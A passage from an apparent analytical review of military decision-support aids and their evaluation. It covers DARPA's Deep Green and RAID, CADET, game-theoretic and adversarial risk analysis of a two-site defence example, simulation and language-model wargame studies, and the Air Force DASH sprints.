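SAIC, a defence contractor, won a Deep Green contract worth more than $42 million if the government took up every option, according to SpaceWar's *SAIC Awarded Contract From DARPA To Support Deep Green Program* (2008). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $10.9 million for the project in fiscal year 2009, an estimated $19.3 million for 2010 and a request for $17.7 million for 2011.

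By February 2010, DARPA had developed the sketching and speech tools, fast models for generating futures, and a way to evaluate those futures automatically. It planned to combine the main parts into a first prototype during fiscal 2010. In fiscal 2011, it intended to demonstrate the system in exercises against "a live, intelligent enemy" and finish handing the technology over to the Army's command systems. It is unclear from public records whether those exercises took place or the Army ever used the complete system. The project therefore provides good evidence that DARPA could build the parts, but no evidence that using them helped commanders fight better.

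The exercises would have mattered because people can easily overestimate how far ahead a program plans. The officers who graded plans from CADET, the earlier planning aid for brigades, never felt that its plans took too little account of the enemy. The plans seemed to anticipate enemy actions several moves ahead, but Kott and Ownby call this largely an illusion, because CADET worked backwards from key events the human planner had already chosen.

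### An enemy who can switch targets

The outpost model uses fixed probabilities for the enemy's next action in each situation. A patrol can change these probabilities, but the enemy does not study the outpost's plan and look for a way around it. A simpler example shows what happens when the enemy does.

A defender has two sites, site one worth 60 and site two worth 40, and one air defence unit that can fully protect either of them. Intelligence officers think there is an 80% chance that the enemy will attack site one and a 20% chance that it will attack site two.

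| Defence plan | Loss if the enemy attacks site one | Loss if the enemy attacks site two | Expected loss if the 80% belief holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend site one | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Always defend site two | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Defend site one 60% of the time, at random | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Always defending site one is clearly best if the belief holds. If the enemy sees where the unit is and switches to site two, the loss rises to 40. The random plan loses 24 on average whatever the enemy does. To find the 60%, let p be the probability of defending site one and make the expected losses from the two attacks equal:

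60 × (1 − p) = 40 × p

This works only if the enemy cannot find out where the unit is before attacking. If enemy drones can watch it arrive, the defender can do no better than leave it at site one and accept a loss of 40. Hiding the unit's position is therefore worth up to 16, which might justify decoy launchers or moving at night.

The loss of 24 is also only an average. Any single attack causes a loss of 0, 40 or 60. A commander who used a random number to choose site two and then lost site one would have a hard time explaining the decision.

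### Fixed probabilities or a guarantee

The best argument for fixed probabilities is that they use what the defender knows about the enemy. If the 80% forecast is right, always defending site one saves 16 compared with the random plan. If the enemy might instead see the unit and switch to site two, always defending site one is still better on average as long as the chance of a switch is below one half. And once a missile is in flight and cannot change its target, the enemy cannot react to the defender's choice of interceptor.

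The main objection is that an attack is a deliberate choice. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, cite warnings by Cox and Brown against treating terrorists' actions like random failures in nature or in engineered systems. Strengthening one site may well redirect an attacker to another, whereas it doesn't change where an earthquake strikes. A forecast that was accurate before the defender moved a unit can therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the intelligence behind it was excellent.

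Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, can protect the defender from that mistake. The random plan guarantees an expected loss of no more than 24, and the defender can calculate it without knowing the enemy's aims or beliefs. The same worst-case approach can guide reconnaissance. In *Value-Based Control of the Observation-Decision Process*, McEneaney, Oran and Cavender propose comparing sensor tasks by how much each would improve the outcome of a combat operation, minus its cost. They measure the improvement using the value that a side can secure against its opponent's best play.

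The drawback of the guarantee is that the random plan does not use good intelligence. If the 80% belief is right and the enemy cannot see the unit, the random plan triples the expected loss from 8 to 24.

Rios and Rios Insua object instead that game theory usually assumes each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and that both know that they know, although enemies try to hide this information. The standard approach makes this assumption to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. A more elaborate version allows for several types of enemy with different aims, but still assumes that the two sides share the same probabilities for those types. There may also be several equilibria, with no clear reason to expect one over another.

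This objection is strong when the two sides value the sites differently. Suppose the defender thinks the enemy values destroying site one at 30 and site two at 60. In equilibrium, the enemy must expect the same gain from attacking either site, so the defender protects site one only a third of the time. If the defender is wrong about the enemy's values and the enemy attacks site one, the expected loss is 40. But the objection does not apply to the 60% plan, which depends only on the defender's own losses and still limits the expected loss to 24.

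Kott and Ownby argue that game theory must be combined with other fields, including models of how people think, because an enemy's plans also depend on its commanders' perceptions, training and biases. They add that games with realistic detail had long been too complex to solve satisfactorily. RAID, a DARPA programme that started in 2004, included a game-solving component.

### Modelling the enemy's own decision

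Adversarial risk analysis, the method that Rios and Rios Insua recommend, is meant to use intelligence about the enemy without treating the enemy's choice as a random event. The defender still ranks actions by expected loss, or by expected utility, where higher is better. But the probability of each attack comes from a model of the enemy's decision. The defender describes what the enemy might want and believe, giving a range for each uncertain quantity. The software draws many combinations from these ranges, finds the enemy's best attack for each one, and estimates each attack's probability from how often it is the best.

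In the two-site example, suppose the enemy cannot see the unit and agrees with the defender about what the sites are worth. It will attack site one if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that the unit is there. The defender does not know the enemy's estimate of that chance. If every estimate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, there is a 60% chance that the enemy will attack site one. The defender should then protect site one, with an expected loss of 16.

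Now suppose the defender is sure that the enemy expects the more valuable site to be guarded, so only values from 50 to 100% are plausible. The chance of an attack on site one falls to 20%, so the defender should protect site two instead, with an expected loss of 12.

To justify that assumption, the defender would have to model how the enemy predicts the defender, which depends on how the enemy thinks the defender predicts the enemy, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua continue this modelling until the defender has no more information to add. They then use a probability distribution that favours no answer and check whether changing it would change the recommendation. If it would, the defender needs more intelligence. *Target Surveillance in Adversarial Environments Using POMDPs* limits the regress with a "level-k" model of the adversary, in which a level-0 player follows a simple rule,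 a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and each higher level responds to the one below.

In one of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the US government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the terrorists belong to a group able to analyse the government's decision, and a 20% chance that they belong to one whose reasoning it understands less well. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each group, hijacking was the best choice 84% of the time for the first and 39% for the second, which gives a weighted average of 75%. Using that estimate, the expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

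With the same utilities, marshals would remain the better choice as long as the probability of an attempted hijacking was above about 31%. The recommendation would therefore hold even if the model of the terrorists had a large error.

Another of their examples is less secure. A defender has divided its resources equally between two sites, and an attacked site survives with a probability equal to its share of them. The attacker can see any transfer between the sites but not the original division. The defender believes that the attacker overestimates site one's original share. The method recommends moving 15% of the total from site one to site two, which leaves 35% and 65%, and predicts a 94% probability that the attacker will choose site two.

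If that prediction is right, the attacked site has about a 63% chance of surviving, compared with 50% under an equal division. If the attacker finds out the true division and chooses site one, the chance is 35%. The defender gains 13 percentage points by exploiting the attacker's supposed mistake, but risks losing 15 if the attacker has not made it.

The strongest argument for adversarial risk analysis is that it separates the assumptions about the enemy, so analysts can challenge each one. One expert can assess the enemy's aims and another its knowledge of the defences. The main objection is that the defender can seldom check these judgements, and a number produced by 10,000 simulations may look more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

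The method also normally assumes that the enemy chooses whatever best serves its aims. Rios and Rios Insua defend this assumption with research suggesting that terrorists tend to use their limited resources where they are likely to succeed and cause significant damage. They add that other models of choice could replace this assumption. They concede that realistic problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, would be too complex to solve without approximations.

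### Buying some protection

A defender can use the forecast without trusting it completely. At the two sites, it could set a limit on the worst-case loss and then, among the plans within that limit, choose the one with the lowest expected loss under the forecast.

| Chance of defending site one | Expected loss if the 80% belief holds | Expected loss if the enemy makes its best choice against the plan |
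|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 24 |
| 75% | 18 | 30 |
| 90% | 12 | 36 |
| 100% | 8 | 40 |

Each unit saved if the belief is correct adds one unit to the worst case. If the intelligence officers were 90% sure of an attack on site one, each unit added to the worst case would save 1.25 units. At 60%, it would save only half a unit, making it much less worthwhile to rely on the forecast.

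## Simulation studies: how well the methods do in computer tests

At the two sites, relying on the 80% forecast helped only if the forecast was right, and there is no way to check that with the formulas. A computer simulation can at least run an attack thousands of times and count the losses, but the programmer's assumptions can affect the result as much as the method being tested.

### A battalion on a Swedish peninsula

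*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that decides where to place a mechanised battalion's platoons. The program represents the test area, Rådmansö near Norrtälje, as 14 boxes connected by roads. The attacker has 13 armoured infantry platoons and 3 tank platoons, and the defender has between 1 and 16 platoons.

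The attacking platoons follow routes taken from a simulated intelligence exercise in 2003. Each one drives from box to box, fights any defenders it meets and carries on if it wins. It never waits or goes around defenders. Tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth give each side's losses, based on the ratio of forces and the type of attack and defence. A unit drops out when its combat value falls to 30% of the original. The simulation ignores terrain and weather.

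Sixteen different platoons could occupy the boxes in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, so the program cannot try them all. It starts with 256 widely varied placements, then makes new ones by moving a platoon in a good placement or combining two good placements. With ten platoons, it assesses about 4,500 placements in an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. It looks for the lowest value of:

1.1 × R − 0.2 × B

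R is the combat value of the attackers who break through, and B is the combat value of the remaining defenders. The program would therefore give up as much as 5.5 units of the defenders' combat value to stop one unit of the attackers'. A commander who needed the battalion again the next day might choose different weights.

The defenders needed seven platoons to stop the attack. In the best placement, one infantry platoon delayed the enemy in a forward box and five waited in another box for the decisive battle. The program sorted its seven-platoon placements into 51 groups of similar ones, and only two groups contained a winning placement. A modest error in the loss tables might therefore turn the win into a defeat.

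The rules also favour the defenders. After they win a fight, they try up to 40 new placements for each surviving platoon, and the simulation keeps the one that turns out best. Because the enemy's routes are fixed, the defenders in effect know where the enemy will go next, so a real battalion would probably need more than seven platoons.

Schubert and colleagues showed that the program's search finds winning placements quickly, but they did not compare its placements with those of an officer or a simple rule. An experienced officer might have found the winning placements too. The program also considers only one enemy plan. A staff could instead calculate each placement's expected loss over several plans, but this would take several times as long.

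### What a correlation of 0.96 measures

Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to score air threats using 26 criteria such as distance, speed and altitude. They then tested it on threats that were not in the training data. In the best run, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the target scores (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). A second run with the same settings gave 0.95, and networks of other sizes gave 0.89 and 0.91.

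The target scores came from another formula. Taşdemir and Atan collected 223 targets from the results of 56 earlier studies, along with the threat scores those studies had assigned. They calculated a second score for each target by adding up the 26 criteria with weights, then combined the two:

Target score = √(published score × weighted sum)

The network's inputs were the same 26 criteria, so it was largely learning to reproduce a calculation made from them. The test did not use any record of whether an aircraft went on to attack.

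Each criterion's weight reflects how often earlier studies used it, not how much danger it indicates. Distance from the air defences appeared in 49 studies and has 13.3% of the weight, while whether the target has launched a missile appeared in three and has 0.8%, so distance counts 16 times as much. A network that reproduced this formula perfectly, with a correlation of 1, could still rank the wrong aircraft first.

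Most of the input data was also estimated. Taşdemir and Atan filled in 4,246 of the 5,798 values, partly by using typical values from targets with similar threat scores. This gives the network indirect information about the answer, which could raise the correlation.

Even a high correlation with real attacks would not make the scores usable as probabilities. Suppose aircraft with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 attack 2%, 4% and 6% of the time. The correlation is perfect, but an air base that used the scores to calculate expected loss would overestimate the chance of attack tenfold.

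To test a system's scores against outcomes, researchers would need records of what many aircraft did after being scored, but such records are scarce and often secret. Expert opinion is a poor substitute because experts disagree. When Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target, the answers varied widely.

### Learning which target to shoot

A simulation of a whole attack can measure the damage, which is closer to what the defender cares about. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates 50 explosive drones flying at an area with three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10. Four fixed weapons defend the area. They take time to turn and half a second to recharge, so they cannot stop every drone.

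Palmas used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the resulting rewards or penalties. The penalty for each drone that hit a zone was the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. After 80 million training steps, Palmas tested the program on 500 new attacks. Average damage was 40.7% of the maximum possible, compared with 52.1% for a hand-written rule. The program also kept its weapons on target 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rule.

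The improvement is large, but the hand-written rule looks weak. It scores each drone and gives priority to the lowest score. For each of the three zones, the rule divides the drone's distance by the zone's value and radius. It then adds the results and divides the total by the drone's explosive power. As a result, distance to the least valuable zone counts ten times as much as distance to the most valuable. If two low-power drones are about to hit the centres of these two zones, the rule gives priority to the one at the least valuable zone, which scores about 0.9, over the one at the most valuable, which scores about 2.9.

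So the rule, as published, would have the defender shoot first at the least threatening drone. It also doesn't account for the drones' speed and direction. The result shows that the program learned something useful, but a fairer comparison would use a rule that estimates when and where each drone will hit, or one of the exact assignment methods.

The drones' paths were fixed before each attack, so they could not react to the defence. The sensors made mistakes, such as classifying 30% of high-power drones as low or medium. But the program was trained with the same error rates, so the test does not show what would happen if the sensors were worse than expected. Palmas leaves decoys and stealth drones to future work.

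*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, the task of assigning interceptors to targets, without training it for the purpose. Ten interceptors faced ten targets heading for three sites. The model received the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and site priorities, and returned a list of assignments. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and standard assignment algorithms did about as well.

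This test used a single scenario with targets that did not manoeuvre. The published procedure also takes its first assignment from the Hungarian algorithm, a fast exact method for matching equal numbers of interceptors and targets. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. The model could therefore have succeeded by repeating the algorithm's answer. Starting from a random assignment would have better tested whether the model could find a good one itself.

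### Language models that write and judge plans

In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models plan an attack by bombers and fighters on a command centre behind several layers of air defence. The attackers followed each plan without changing it, while the defence could respond. The same plans faced different defences, so the results also show how much the choice of simulated opponent matters.

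One defence followed simple rules, another used the language model GLM-5 to make its decisions, and the third used a smaller model that Huang and colleagues had trained to predict where the attackers would go next. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the easier of two scenarios.

| Model that planned the attack | Rule-based defence | GLM-5 defence | Predictive defence |
|---|---|---|---|
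| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 100 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| GLM-5 | 28 | Not tested | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7 | 67 | 4 |

Plans from Qwen3-Max-Thinking look nearly useless against the rule-based defence and fairly good against GLM-5. The GLM-5 result may rest on only three runs, since every average reported for it is a multiple of one third. But Gemini's plans also did much better against GLM-5 than against either of the other defences.

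Huang and colleagues' planner divides the work among several language-model agents and checks the resulting plan for rule violations. Averaged over both scenarios, its plans succeeded 61% of the time against the predictive defence, compared with 49% for Gemini's. The paper's headline gain, from 72% with a single model to 86% with the full planner, comes from tests against the weaker rule-based defence.

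Prediction did not always help the defence. One attack plan succeeded 90% of the time against a defence using an earlier version of the predictive model, compared with 62% against a defence with no prediction. That version gave every aircraft equal importance in training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys may have distorted its predictions. After they retrained the model to give more importance to the bombers, the same plan succeeded 53% of the time.

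They also compared three ways of ranking seven plans. Human experts agreed with the simulation except that they swapped the top two. One plan suffered heavy losses in the simulation and ranked sixth, but a language model that only read the plans ranked it fourth. The simulation is not a perfect standard, however. It ranked Plan 7 last, but another table in the paper gives a Plan 7 the highest success rate of seven plans against the predictive defence. Unless these are different plans, the results are hard to reconcile.

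Other tests use language models to grade written decisions instead of simulating the battle. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The judges used checklists to score target choice, use of resources, timing and force protection from 0 to 1. When neither side was more than twice as strong as the other, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 and the small model Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.36. When one side was more than three times as strong, their scores fell to 0.76 and 0.09.

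The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also tested. In every type of scenario, Claude and GPT beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only closed commercial model that was not a judge. DeepSeek likewise beat the other two large open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges may be better models, but the test cannot rule out that they favoured their own answers.

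A judge may also assess the same action differently the second time. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured this using 378 actions from a non-military exercise, with Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each judge set the difficulty of an action, and a die roll then decided whether it succeeded. When a judge reassessed the same actions with the same rolls, 14 to 16% of the outcomes changed if it could set the difficulty freely, compared with 3 to 6% if it started from a rulebook's difficulty figure and could adjust it.

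Averages can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight. A planning aid that uses an AI judge could therefore recommend a different plan each time it runs, even if its average score stays steady.

### Enemies written by the designers

In many of these studies, the people who designed the method also designed the simulated enemy. They know which behaviour their software handles well and may unintentionally give the enemy that behaviour. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, wrote rules for ranking air threats, adjusted them in simulation and ran one scenario 500 times. One of the main findings, that a fast, very lethal target nearby gets a higher priority than a slow, distant one, was already built into the rules.

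Researchers have less of this freedom when they use an independent simulator. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests plans for air strikes in Command: Modern Operations, an existing wargame with a public database of aircraft, sensors and weapons. The researchers therefore did not have to invent performance figures for the weapons, but their software still places the forces on both sides.

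Testing in only a few scenarios is another weakness, because the result may depend on which side has the easier task. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports how a language-model agent did in 16 wargame scenarios against the game's built-in red and blue opponents. Its average win rate ranged from 5 to 65%. In one scenario it won every game against the blue opponent and none against the red one, so testing it against only one of them would have been misleading.

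A defensive plan can win less often when the enemy has several plans to choose from. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) kept the friendly side's plan fixed in 50 invented scenarios. The friendly side won 92% of the time when the enemy used one randomly generated plan, but 82% when the enemy generated eight plans and used the one with the highest quality score.

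The enemy in that test chose the plan that looked best in general, without checking which plan would do the most damage to the friendly plan. A real opponent would try to find that out. At the two sites, a test with an enemy that never switched targets would also have missed the main risk of always defending site one.

### Testing against a hidden enemy

A stronger test would have a separate team write the enemy's behaviour and keep it secret. The designers could develop their software against some example enemies, but would have to stop changing it before it was tested against the others. The testers would report the worst result as well as the average, since an opponent who finds a weakness will keep using it. They could then let the simulated enemy learn from each round. Human opponents in war games can adapt in ways no programmer anticipated, but they cannot play thousands of games.

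For the Swedish battalion, the other team might write ten hidden attack plans, including one that goes around the main defensive position and one that waits for the defenders to move. If seven platoons stopped the attack on the fixed routes but failed against most of the hidden plans, the commander would know not to rely on seven platoons.

### Checking probabilities against frequencies

Testers can check a system's calibration in simulation because they know what each aircraft was doing. They group the cases by the probability of attack the system gave and count the attacks in each group.

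Suppose a system gives a set of cases a 0.8 probability of attack, but only 60% of them are attacks. If each aircraft is either an attacker or harmless, and the losses are those from the air base example, engaging appears to be the best choice at 0.8, with an expected loss of 28 compared with 48.6 for passive measures. At the true frequency of 60%, the expected loss is 46 for engaging and 37.2 for passive measures, so the error in the probability changes which action appears best.

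A system can pass this check without being useful. If 10% of aircraft are attackers, a system that gives every aircraft a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell them apart. The Brier score also rewards a system for separating the cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σₙ (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pₙ is the stated probability for case n, and oₙ is 1 if the attack happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The system that always gives 0.1 scores 0.09. A system scores 0.05 if it gives 0.5 to a fifth of the aircraft, half of which attack, and 0 to the rest, none of which attack.

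Calibration can also fail if attackers are rarer in real use than in the test. A pattern of behaviour that correctly gets a probability of 0.8 when half the aircraft are attackers should get 0.31 when only one in ten is.

To show with 95% confidence that a system would engage fewer than one in 1,000 harmless aircraft, testers would need about 3,000 harmless flights without a mistaken engagement. A computer can easily simulate that many, but the result applies only to the kinds of harmless flight that the simulation includes.

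The Swedish program, the threat-scoring network and Palmas's drone defence do not give probabilities for enemy plans, so testers could not check them in this way without first converting each system's output into a probability.

### Putting errors in on purpose

Testers should also feed the system wrong or incomplete information. Li and colleagues tested models this way by removing 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences in each scenario, or by replacing the same shares of tactical information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They report that the models' performance fell severely as they removed more information.

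Changing an input can also reveal a fault in the test itself. When Vidra and colleagues varied how their software framed each scenario, the plans' scores did not change, because the software stored the setting but never used it. The unchanged scores could have looked like evidence that the planner was robust. After the team fixed the fault, the framing affected the scores.

The most useful errors to simulate are those that the software's model leaves out. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly near the air base, in the proportions given by the software's priors, and the software assumes that its IFF equipment works. It ranks "engage" first whenever an aircraft is silent and heading for the base. The software will recommend engaging about 21 harmless aircraft if the equipment works and about 200 if it is broken. A test with only working equipment would miss nearly all of these mistakes.

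## Experiments with people using the aids

In 2005, DARPA's RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) tested software in war games against a team of human opponents. The software was meant to predict what irregular fighters in a city would do over the next half hour and to recommend countermoves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments in which commanders fought the same battle twice, once with RAID's advice and once with advice from four experienced people.

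### How RAID predicted the enemy

Kott and Ownby (2005) wrote in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* that existing planning aids ignored fighters' emotions, did not consider that the enemy might see through a plan and counter it, and could not reason about deception. RAID had a component for each problem.

The first component used a Bayesian network to estimate each enemy team's emotions, desires and goals from its actions. It then ran simulated copies of the team, called "ghosts", to explore what the team might do next.

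The second component predicted movements and firefights. It treated the battle as a game in which each side responds to the other, and used rules of thumb to limit the search to a few promising moves. Since the enemy's best move depends on what the friendly side does, the software also had to work out good friendly moves, which it recommended to the commander. The commander saw both sides' moves on an animated map.

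The third component looked for deception. Among other things, it compared what the enemy would have to give up to carry out a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked. Its designers also meant it to infer hidden forces and recognise decoys, but the 2005 games had no hidden forces, so it could only look for feints.

### Paired games

Each game lasted about two hours in an Army combat simulator and covered one square kilometre of a city. The friendly side had 18 teams of four soldiers and five Stryker armoured vehicles. The enemy had 20 teams of three, each with rifles and a rocket launcher. The missions drew on battles in places such as Mogadishu and Fallujah, and included protecting government buildings, rescuing a downed aircrew and capturing an insurgent leader.

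Five experienced wargamers played the enemy and could use any tactics. When the friendly side had to protect four buildings, the wargamers sometimes attacked all four and sometimes concentrated on one or two. The friendly commander usually tried to protect every building but occasionally gave one up to defend the others better.

In one game of each pair, the commander got advice from two operations experts and two intelligence experts, and in the other from RAID. The organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions and recommendations. RAID took two minutes on average to produce a prediction, and never more than five.

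The same commander played both games of a pair, with the same mission and starting positions. The organisers separated the games by several days and varied which adviser came first, so that practice would not always favour the same one. The commanders could see who was advising them, but the organisers did not tell the enemy players whether they faced RAID or the staff, and the players said afterwards that they could not tell.

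The score combined progress towards the mission, enemy deaths, friendly losses and harm to bystanders, with weights that depended on the type of mission. RAID beat the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs. In the second experiment, which had nine pairs, commanders averaged 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and the standard deviation was 10.

### Could it have been luck?

If RAID and the staff were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss. The probability that RAID would win at least 11 of 18 is then:

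P(11 or more wins) = Σₖ₌₁₁¹⁸ C(18, k) / 2¹⁸ = 63,004 / 262,144 = 0.24

Here C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose which k pairs RAID wins. A result this good would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. RAID would have needed 13 wins to bring that probability below 5%, the usual standard.

The scores lead to a similar conclusion. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81%, so a lead this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the two advisers were equally good. If the standard deviation of 10 is for the differences between paired scores, which is consistent with the 81% figure, the 95% confidence interval for RAID's true advantage runs from about −4.5 to +11 points.

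The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a difference the size of the 3.2-point lead, which is about a third of a standard deviation. DARPA would have needed about 60 pairs, or 240 hours of play, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage that large.

DARPA wanted a small staff with RAID to match, not beat, the score of a large staff without it. Ownby and Kott say there was statistically significant evidence that RAID was at least as effective as the staff. But failing to find a difference does not prove that two advisers are equally good. To show that, the testers would have to decide beforehand how large a deficit they could accept, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. These scores can't rule out a deficit of four points.

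The comparison put RAID at a disadvantage in one respect, because it was measured against a dedicated staff, which a commander at this level would not normally have during an urban battle. A commander with no adviser would have been the more realistic comparison, but the experiments did not include one.

### Better predictions with nothing hidden

RAID predicted where enemy teams would go much better than the staff did. On average, the staff's predictions were off by twice the distance. In some games, RAID placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams within one building of where they went. Both sets of predictions improved as the battle went on and the enemy's destinations became clearer.

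Players and staff said afterwards that RAID kept track of every team, while people became distracted by single events. But in 2005 both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, and the software received exact positions for all 20 enemy teams. A real commander might have reports on only a few and would have to work out where the rest might be.

The evidence on deception is much weaker. The enemy players attempted nine feints, of which RAID spotted four and the staff three. Ownby and Kott acknowledge that a difference of one could easily be luck. They do not report how often RAID or the staff saw a feint where there was none. The 2005 design included a count of these false alarms, because an adviser that called every movement a feint would spot every real one without helping the commander tell which movements were feints.

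RAID recognised demoralised or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. The organisers had told some enemy players to act out particular emotions and record how they did so, which let the researchers check whether the judgements were correct. This shows that RAID could recognise acted emotions, but real fighters may show fear differently or pretend to be afraid.

In one mission, RAID identified a "cowardly" team beside the friendly force. The commander decided not to reinforce that side and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. The decision worked, but one success doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Suppose reinforcing would have lost the commander 5 points through delay, and an attack on the exposed side would have lost 60. Leaving it exposed would be the better choice only if the probability of an attack was below about 8%, and the commander could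 not get that probability from the label "cowardly".

The commanders also had less freedom than they would in battle. Ownby and Kott wanted the scores to reflect RAID's advice, so they required commanders to follow its general recommendations and change only what they had to in order to carry them out. This helped the researchers measure the quality of the advice, but they couldn't learn whether commanders would have rejected its worst suggestions or ignored its best ones.

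DARPA planned for each side to start the second phase with about 25% of the information about where the opposing forces were, instead of complete information. Limited sensors and delayed communications would make it harder to learn more. Active-duty soldiers would serve as the staff, and RAID would have to predict at least an hour ahead instead of half an hour. The target for the third phase was at least five hours. Success in the 2005 games is weak evidence of how RAID would do under these conditions, because the first phase never required it to find a hidden enemy.

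### CADET's plans in disguise

In the blind test of CADET, the planning aid for brigades, Kott, Budd and colleagues (*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, 2016) disguised some of the plans in case officers marked a plan up or down because it looked computer-made. The RAID experiments could not remove this source of bias.

The researchers took five plans that human staffs had written by hand in earlier exercises, and used the CADET software to plan the same five operations. Each plan was a synchronisation matrix, a table that shows what every part of the force should do in each period. The researchers then made two versions of each plan without changing its substance. One had spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to make it look human-written, and the other had standard terms and a uniform style to make it look machine-made.

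This produced 20 packages. Each of the nine judges graded four packages, each from a different operation. On the ten-point scale, 5 meant quality typical of current Army practice. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, both slightly below that level.

Kott and colleagues found no bias against plans that looked computer-made. If anything, looking machine-made seems to have helped the human plans, which averaged 3.9 in their original style, the lowest of the four groups. The highest group average was 5.0, and the overall figures imply that it went to the same human plans after the researchers had tidied them to look machine-made.

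A gain of about one point from neater presentation would be larger than the difference between CADET and the staffs. The gain could be due to chance, since each group had only about nine gradings and the standard deviation was around 2. The possibility is still a reason for future tests to give every plan the same format, since a neat but faulty plan might otherwise get a better grade than an untidy but sound one.

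The main comparison uses 36 gradings, about 18 for each source. If the gradings were independent, CADET's true average could be anywhere from about a point and a half below the staffs' average to about a point above it.

The saving in time is much clearer, though the figures are approximate. Nobody had recorded how long the original staffs took, so Kott and colleagues estimated 16 person-hours from what people at similar exercises remembered, typically four or five officers working for three or four hours. CADET's 0.4 person-hours excludes the time to enter the commander's sketch and statement, because the researchers expected future staffs to receive them in digital form. Even if entering them took an hour, planning with CADET would take less than a tenth of the staff's time.

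A retired Army officer also helped CADET by reviewing each plan and changing or deleting up to 3% of its entries. So few changes could mean the plans needed little correction or the officer missed some mistakes. To find out, the researchers could have put known errors into the plans and counted how many the officer caught.

Such errors may be hard to spot. Users had difficulty understanding CADET's matrices even though the layout was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly as an explanation of someone else's. Officers who receive a finished plan have to work out the reasons for each entry, which they would have learned by writing the plan themselves. CADET's matrices were also unusually large and detailed, which some judges strongly disliked.

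A separate trial at Fort Leavenworth came closer to real use. Two teams, each of eight officers with 11 to 23 years of service, worked through the full planning process. One team used traditional methods and the other used a set of aids that included CADET. The team with the aids finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality. The organisers had feared that the software would make officers plan by the book and become predictable, but they saw no sign of this.

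Because only one team used each method, the trial can't separate the effect of the software from differences between the teams. If the faster team had better planners, the aids might have lowered the quality of its work without anyone noticing. The teams could have swapped methods for a second operation, as RAID's commanders did.

### The Air Force's sprints

Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested newer tools in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build the tools in Las Vegas alongside the people who will try them, battle managers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Each of the first three events dealt with one step in planning, and a later event called MASH combined the steps.

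| Event | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Identify possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid options | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes | No comparison published | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
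| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one captain | No comparison published | No share published |

The figures for DASH 1 come from the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Battle managers first worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar ones with them. Because the unaided work always came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. A sevenfold gain is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but the Air Force could have measured the effect of practice by having half the crews start with the tools.

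### Fast options and subtle mistakes

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in one hour. It also reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

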